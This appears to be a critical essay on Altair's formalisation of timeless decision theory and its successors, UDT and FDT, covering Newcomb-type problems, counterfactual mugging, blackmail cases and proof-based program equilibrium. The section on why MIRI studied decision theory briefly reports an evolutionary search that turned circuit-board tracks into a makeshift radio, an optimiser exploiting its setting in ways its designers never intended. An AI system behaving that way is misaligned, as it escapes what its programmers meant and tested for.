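TDT is the only theory that gives the answer Altair favours on all three problems, which fits his claim that it "consistently wins". But he calculates TDT's answer for only one of them. EDT gives the same answers as TDT on two of the problems, so TDT's only advantage over EDT here is in the toxoplasmosis case, where Altair never applies TDT.

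In the missing calculation, the chance of illness stays at 15% whichever action the agent considers, because the parasite doesn't carry out her decision computation and so no arrow runs to it from the logical node. TDT therefore gives −14 for adoring cats and −15 for abstaining, the same values as CDT.

Yudkowsky works through a similar case more carefully. In his story, a gene makes people prone to fatal throat abscesses and inclined to chew gum, which gives some protection. Among carriers, 89% of those who chew gum die, compared with 99% of those who don't; among non-carriers, the figures are 8% and 11%. In his diagram, the gene determines which of two decision computations a person carries out but doesn't influence what either computation outputs. An agent who imagines a different output must then imagine it for everyone who shares her computation. This doesn't change who carries the gene,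 so chewing gum improves her odds of survival whatever her chance of carrying it.

So the last cell is correct. But it is a weak reason to prefer TDT to EDT, because the tickle defence leads an EDT agent to the same answer, though it may also lead the agent to take both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

TDT's advantage over CDT is larger, but "consistently" is too strong here as well. Suppose that 60% of a population follow TDT and 40% follow CDT, and that they play Altair's game without knowing whom they face. The TDT agents cooperate, because they expect 2.2 from cooperating and 2.0 from defecting. The CDT agents defect and average 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 2 = 3.2. A TDT agent can't get 3.2 by defecting, because if her computation led her to defect, every other TDT agent would defect too. But anyone who criticizes CDT because one-boxers end up richer has to accept that CDT agents end up richer in this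 case.

### Spohn's intention nodes

The philosopher Wolfgang Spohn had also tried to reach these answers by adding nodes to CDT's networks. He had defended taking both boxes since the 1970s and then changed his mind. *Reversing 30 years of discussion* (Spohn, 2012) gives the decision its own node, separate from the act. This node represents the agent's state of mind, made up of her beliefs, her desires and the intention they lead to. If she was already resolved to take one box before the predictor made its forecast, her state of mind caused both the forecast and her later act, and CDT itself recommends taking one box. If she decides only when standing in front of the boxes, CDT recommends taking both.

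Spohn concedes that it sounds strange to say people were committed all along to a choice they had never thought about. He compares it to the belief that there are no polar bears in Africa, which people hold without having considered the question.

Altair is right that intention nodes are not quite the same as logical nodes, but misdescribes Spohn's earlier paper in writing that it "fails to achieve mutual cooperation" in the one-shot prisoner's dilemma. In *Dependency Equilibria and the Causal Structure of Decision and Game Situations* (2003), Spohn sets out to show that cooperation in that game can be rational, and concludes that full rationality demands it. The mathematics paper *Dependency Equilibria* (2024) also describes his purpose as showing that cooperation can be rational.

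Spohn's argument starts from a new kind of equilibrium, the dependency equilibrium, in which each player maximises expected utility conditional on her own action, and the two players' actions may be correlated. In a Nash equilibrium, by contrast, no player can do better by changing her own action while the other's stays fixed. Mutual cooperation is a dependency equilibrium of the game, and no other is better for either player. To explain the correlation, Spohn draws a double arrow between the players' decision nodes, which means that their states of mind influence each other over time. He accepts that without this arrow both players should defect.

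A fairer criticism of the double arrow than Altair's is that the prisoners sit in separate cells, so it is hard to see how their states of mind could influence each other. Spohn answers that the connection comes from their shared rationality and needs no communication. In a dialogue at the end of the paper, he compares the prisoners to entangled photons, which his imagined critic finds far-fetched.

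A logical node accounts for the correlation without either player influencing the other, as it did for two machines on different continents. This is an advantage over Spohn's approach, but it depends on knowing when two minds are carrying out the same computation, and Altair has no general rule for that.

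## From timeless to functional decision theory

Yudkowsky put off stating a formal algorithm for timeless decision theory (TDT) in his 2010 paper, and Altair supplied one. In 2014 Soares and Fallenstein explained why MIRI thought decision theory mattered for AI, and they favoured updateless decision theory (UDT) instead of TDT. In October 2017 Yudkowsky and Soares presented functional decision theory (FDT), which replaced TDT.

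Altair's report had little visible influence on the papers that led from timeless to functional decision theory. Soares and Fallenstein cite it once, for the view that identical agents should cooperate. Their shorter conference version, *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, makes the same point without citing it. Yudkowsky and Soares don't cite it, though they structure their comparison of the theories in the same way. That resemblance could just as well come from Yudkowsky's 2010 paper, which they do cite. The clearest documented use of the report is outside MIRI, in the kitten problem of *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*.

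### Why MIRI studied decision theory

Soares and Fallenstein feared that a very capable AI might make a disastrous choice in a situation its programmers had not encountered or imagined. Testing can't rule this out. They cite an evolutionary search that would have produced an oscillating circuit in simulation, but on real hardware turned the tracks of its circuit board into a makeshift radio that amplified signals from nearby computers. They wanted a formal definition of the best decision, even one that no computer could carry out, so that programmers would know what their practical methods should approximate.

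Soares and Fallenstein argue that a CDT agent able to rewrite itself would only partly correct its way of deciding, so this work can't all be left to the AI. Suppose someone is about to copy the agent and have it play the prisoner's dilemma against its copy, where mutual cooperation is worth 2 to each and mutual defection 1. Before the copying, the agent can cause both players to cooperate by rewriting itself, so it does. If it hasn't rewritten itself by then, it has no reason to do so later, because a change to one copy has no causal effect on the other.

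A CDT agent therefore repairs itself only for problems that begin after the repair, and anyone who holds its original source code can exploit this. In their "retro blackmail" problem, a researcher has that code and is deciding whether to deploy a virus. The virus will cost her and the agent $150 million each unless the agent pays her $100 million, and she will deploy it only if she is confident that the agent will pay. Before she decides, the agent can rewrite itself to refuse. But she bases her prediction on the old code, so rewriting can't change it. If she deploys the virus anyway, refusing costs the agent $50 million more than paying. So the agent leaves itself unchanged, and it might even pay $49 million to stop someone else from making the change.

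### Where do the logical nodes go?

A logical node would give the agent the connection it misses here, because the researcher's prediction and the agent's choice come from the same computation. Altair lists the placement of such nodes as an open problem. TDT needs a method for identifying which nodes stand for the same or similar calculations and for choosing the conditional probabilities that link them. He compares this to the symbol grounding problem in AI, the question of how symbols get their meaning. The rules for calculating with a network are clear, but it is less clear what its nodes stand for.

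Soares and Fallenstein point out that an accurate model of the world might describe molecules and not algorithms. They ask whether an agent would recognise its own algorithm in such a model if the opponent's version were written in another programming language or deliberately obscured.

Even a perfect method for detecting copies would not be enough. Suppose the opponent does the same as the agent 80% of the time and the opposite 20% of the time. Each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and a lone cooperator gets 0. Cooperating is then worth 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 and defecting 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.4. This is easy to work out given a network in which the agent's algorithm and a random variable both have arrows to the opponent's choice. But detecting copies wouldn't produce that network, because the opponent is not a copy. The problem is harder still if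 the opponent acts on a rough mental model of the agent. The opponent's algorithm then correlates with the agent's, and Soares and Fallenstein have no rule for how far a change in the output of one should change the output of the other.

By 2017 there was doubt about supposing that a decision function gives a different output. A function has only one output for a given input, so a different one is as impossible as a different answer to a sum. Yudkowsky and Soares consider asking instead what would happen if the agent used a different function. This doesn't help, because Newcomb's predictor forecasts the output of the function the agent really uses. The agent would have to imagine the predictor forecasting as though that function behaved differently, which is the supposition the agent was trying to avoid.

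They think the difficulty is technical rather than philosophical, since mathematicians reason comfortably about unsettled claims that may turn out to be contradictory. But they admit that nobody has a satisfactory account of how to do this. They call learning these dependencies from observation and experiment "perhaps the largest open problem in the study of functional decision theory", and they are unsure whether Pearl's kind of network can represent them satisfactorily. Levinstein and Soares make a similar admission in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, their 2020 defence of FDT in the *Journal of Philosophy*. *Functional decision theory has open problems within it, but it is correct* quotes them as saying that there is "no full theory of counterlogicals" and that FDT needs one to succeed.

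Altair's other open problems are related to this one. He asks how an agent should assign probabilities to mathematical claims it can't yet prove, and how it could learn a causal network that includes itself. He also asks how to distinguish chance from logical uncertainty. If the universe is deterministic, every probability could express ignorance of what the laws of physics imply. MIRI's later work on logical induction made progress on assigning probabilities to mathematical claims, but it doesn't specify what would follow if an agent's own computation had a different output.

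### Counterfactual mugging

TDT also has a fault that Altair doesn't mention. It shows up in counterfactual mugging, a problem Vladimir Nesov described in March 2009, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of decision theory*. A reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, the predictor asks you for $100. If it lands heads, the predictor gives you $10,000, but only if it predicts that you would have paid after tails. You know all this, the coin has landed tails, and the predictor asks for the money.

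Before the toss, a policy of paying has an expected value of 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950, and refusing has an expected value of zero. After the coin has landed tails, paying just costs you $100.

A TDT agent refuses to pay. In Altair's description, the rest of the agent infers a network from its observations and passes it to the decision algorithm, so the network already has the coin at tails when the algorithm compares the options. The logical node still has an arrow to the predictor's forecast, but the forecast affects the payoff only if the coin lands heads, which now has probability zero. Paying is therefore worth −$100 and refusing is worth $0.

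Before the toss, the same agent would have committed to paying. This is a problem for Altair, who writes that correct answers to Newcomblike problems are essential for "dynamic consistency", or carrying out the plans one would have made earlier. The fault doesn't appear in his own examples because the agent in them never observes anything that bears on the prediction.

Still, refusing is not obviously a mistake, because you have seen the coin and the $10,000 is no longer available. Someone who agrees with Schwarz that a profitable disposition can lead to irrational choices may well conclude that paying is irrational here.

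UDT recommends paying. Wei Dai set it out in August 2009 in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, a post on LessWrong, the discussion forum where much of this work first appeared. He wrote that there seemed little hope of Yudkowsky publishing TDT soon, so he would try to combine the forum's ideas with some of his own. Dai's decision algorithm knows its own source code, has all its memories and perceptions as a string of data, and must choose an output. It looks for the response to that data that would have been best in advance, when heads still had a probability of one half, instead of using the data to rule out possibilities. Altair's report doesn't cite Dai's post, which was more than three years old by then.

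Dai revised the theory in February 2010 so that it chooses a policy, which assigns an action to every possible observation. Suppose two people who reason identically wake up in separate rooms, one red and one blue. Each presses button A or button B, and both win $100 if they press different buttons. If each considers only what to do in her own room, neither button looks better. But the policy "A in the red room, B in the blue room" wins, as does its reverse, and if they break ties in the same way, they will both choose the same policy.

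Soares and Fallenstein thought decision theory needed two ideas, choosing policies and logical dependence. A version of CDT that chooses policies would refuse many blackmailers but would still pay in the retro blackmail problem, because it does not account for the link between the agent and its old source code. TDT accounts for that link but updates on its observations too early.

### Functional decision theory

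FDT keeps TDT's logical node and drops the early updating. Yudkowsky and Soares define it in their equation 4:

FDT(P, G, x) = the action *a* that maximises E(V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a))

P is the agent's probability distribution, G is a graph of how things depend on one another, x is what she has observed, and V is the payoff. The FDT(P, G, x) inside the brackets is a node in the graph that stands for the output of her decision procedure on those inputs.

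She intervenes on this node much as in the last step of Altair's procedure, with two differences. One is that the observation x appears only in the node's name. It determines which node an FDT agent intervenes on, but she does not condition the rest of her model on it. In counterfactual mugging, she intervenes on the node for her response to tails. This node affects both what she does after tails and what the predictor forecasts after heads, and each side of the coin keeps its probability of one half.

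| | Pay | Refuse |
|---|---|---|
| TDT, after tails | −$100 | $0 |
| FDT, after tails | $4,950 | $0 |

The other difference is that Altair's TDT agent adds the logical nodes to the network herself, whereas the FDT agent receives a network that already contains them. This makes the definition tidier, but it moves the problem of where to put the nodes from the procedure to the inputs without solving it.

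Yudkowsky and Soares apply FDT to a blackmailer whose computer program will publish damaging information, costing the agent $1,000,000, unless the agent pays $1,000. The blackmailer runs the program only if she predicts that the agent will pay. An agent who treats the arrival of the blackmail letter as settled will pay. The FDT agent refuses even after receiving the letter, because agents who refuse rarely get such letters.

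If the blackmailer wrongly targets an agent who refuses 0.09% of the time, refusing costs $900 on average and paying costs $1,000, so she still refuses. At any error rate above 0.1% she would pay. (The paper has her paying at 0.011%, but refusing would then cost only $110. The authors probably meant 0.11%.)

LessWrong's article on TDT, which the MIRI researcher Abram Demski last edited in February 2025, describes FDT as an attempt to write up the shared motivation of TDT and UDT. On this account, FDT is TDT's successor because it keeps the idea of logical causation but backs away from TDT's "fundamental mistake" of updating. The article also calls FDT neutral on whether to update. That may be true of the general framework, but not of equation 4, which leaves out the conditioning.

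Yudkowsky and Soares had hoped Dai would co-author the paper. According to the same article, he declined because it relied heavily on intuitions from CDT and treated a decision procedure's output as a cause, whereas he had meant UDT to be closer to EDT. A footnote in the paper allows for his approach if someone can define probabilities conditional on false logical statements. An FDT agent could then condition on her procedure's output instead of intervening on it. So Dai's version would also need a solution to the problem of logical counterfactuals.

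### Programs that read each other's source code

Altair contrasts TDT with programs that play the prisoner's dilemma after reading each other's source code, which don't need networks. Moshe Tennenholtz showed in 2004 that a program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself will cooperate with itself. But this approach is fragile, because the program defects against one that differs by a single character, even if the two behave identically.

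Slepnev's program avoids this by cooperating if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate. Two such programs don't get stuck waiting for each other, because of a result in logic called Löb's theorem. Under this theorem, a formal system that can prove "if S is provable, then S is true" can also prove S. Let S be "both programs cooperate". If S is provable, each program will find a proof that the other cooperates, so both will cooperate, which makes S true. S is therefore provable by the theorem, and the programs cooperate even if their code is different.

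Altair mentioned a forthcoming paper by Patrick LaVictoire that made some progress on the problem of wasted cooperation. LaVictoire and five colleagues published *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem* in 2014. It describes a program called PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it can also prove that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects. An unconditional cooperator fails this test, so PrudentBot defects against it, but PrudentBot still cooperates with itself and with Slepnev's program.

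This is how Altair thought a TDT agent should behave. But PrudentBot follows a rule made for one game and needs to read its opponent's code, so it is not a general formalisation of TDT. Soares and Fallenstein cite the paper only for doing something "vaguely similar" to recognising copies, in restricted settings.

They also describe a version of UDT that uses proofs for any decision problem. It treats the whole environment as a program and goes through the possible outcomes from best to worst, looking for a proof that some action leads to each one. Against a copy in the prisoner's dilemma, it finds no proof that either action earns 3, but then finds a proof that cooperating earns 2, so it cooperates. Nobody has to place a logical node, because the proof search finds the copies.

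But searching for proofs can also give the wrong answer. Consider a trivial program that always picks "low" from the options high, medium and low, which are worth 3, 2 and 1. One can prove that it does not pick medium. Since anything follows from a false statement, one can also prove that if it picks medium, it gets 3. A search for the program's best option may therefore return "medium". Soares and Fallenstein report that this does not happen when the algorithm analyses its own choices, but they still doubt that logical implication correctly describes what would happen if an agent acted differently.

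### Mechanised causal graphs

In 2023 MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli returned to graphs and made a comparison much like Altair's. In *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, they give every variable an extra parent, called its mechanism, which determines how the variable responds to its other parents. A decision's mechanism is the agent's decision rule, which specifies what she would do after each possible observation. In Newcomb's problem, an arrow from this rule to the predictor's mechanism represents the predictor's knowledge of the agent.

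CDT and EDT treat the decision as before and condition on what the agent has observed. FDT intervenes on the decision rule, does not condition on observations, and uses a graph whose arrows can stand for logical as well as physical dependence. MacDermott and his colleagues combine these features in other ways to get six theories.

Yudkowsky and Soares test the theories on a version of Newcomb's problem in which both boxes are transparent. The predictor puts $1 million in one box only if it predicts that the agent would leave the $1,000 in the other box after seeing the million. If the predictor is 99% accurate, an agent who would always take both boxes averages $11,000. An agent who would leave the $1,000 when she sees the million, and take it otherwise, averages $990,010.

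| | Transparent boxes | Prisoner's dilemma with a twin |
|---|---|---|
| EDT | Two boxes | Cooperate |
| CDT | Two boxes | Defect |
| FDT with updating | Two boxes | Cooperate |
| EDT without updating | One box | Cooperate |
| CDT without updating | One box | Defect |
| FDT | One box | Cooperate |

The authors believed that nobody had described the third of these theories before, though it had some similarity to Spohn's work. They don't mention TDT or Altair, but TDT seems to belong in that row, since it uses logical dependence and updates on observations. The table also separates updatelessness from logical causation, which are easy to confuse. An agent takes only one box in the transparent Newcomb problem because she does not update, and she can cooperate with her twin without any notion of logical causation, as an EDT agent does.

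They also explain more precisely than Altair could why the logical nodes are so hard to place. A researcher could in principle learn what CDT requires from a randomised trial, by assigning actions at random to agents in the same situation and recording the results. For CDT without updating, she could randomly assign decision rules instead. But FDT requires knowing what would happen if every instance of an algorithm had a different output, and nobody knows how to test that by experiment, even in principle.

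They suggest avoiding the problem by using EDT without updating, which needs only observed correlations. For example, an agent using it would refuse to pay in the evidential blackmail described earlier, because a policy of refusing costs less on average. In *MIRI/OP exchange about decision theory*, a discussion between MIRI researchers and staff of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Joe Carlsmith asked for a case where this version of EDT and FDT disagree. Nick Beckstead tentatively proposed the smoking lesion. MacDermott and his colleagues give the same example, and add that philosophers question whether the smoking lesion problem is well defined.

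If they are right, an agent could get most of the benefits claimed for FDT without logical nodes. She would still have to learn the correlations by watching agents similar enough to herself, so she would need a way to judge which agents those are.
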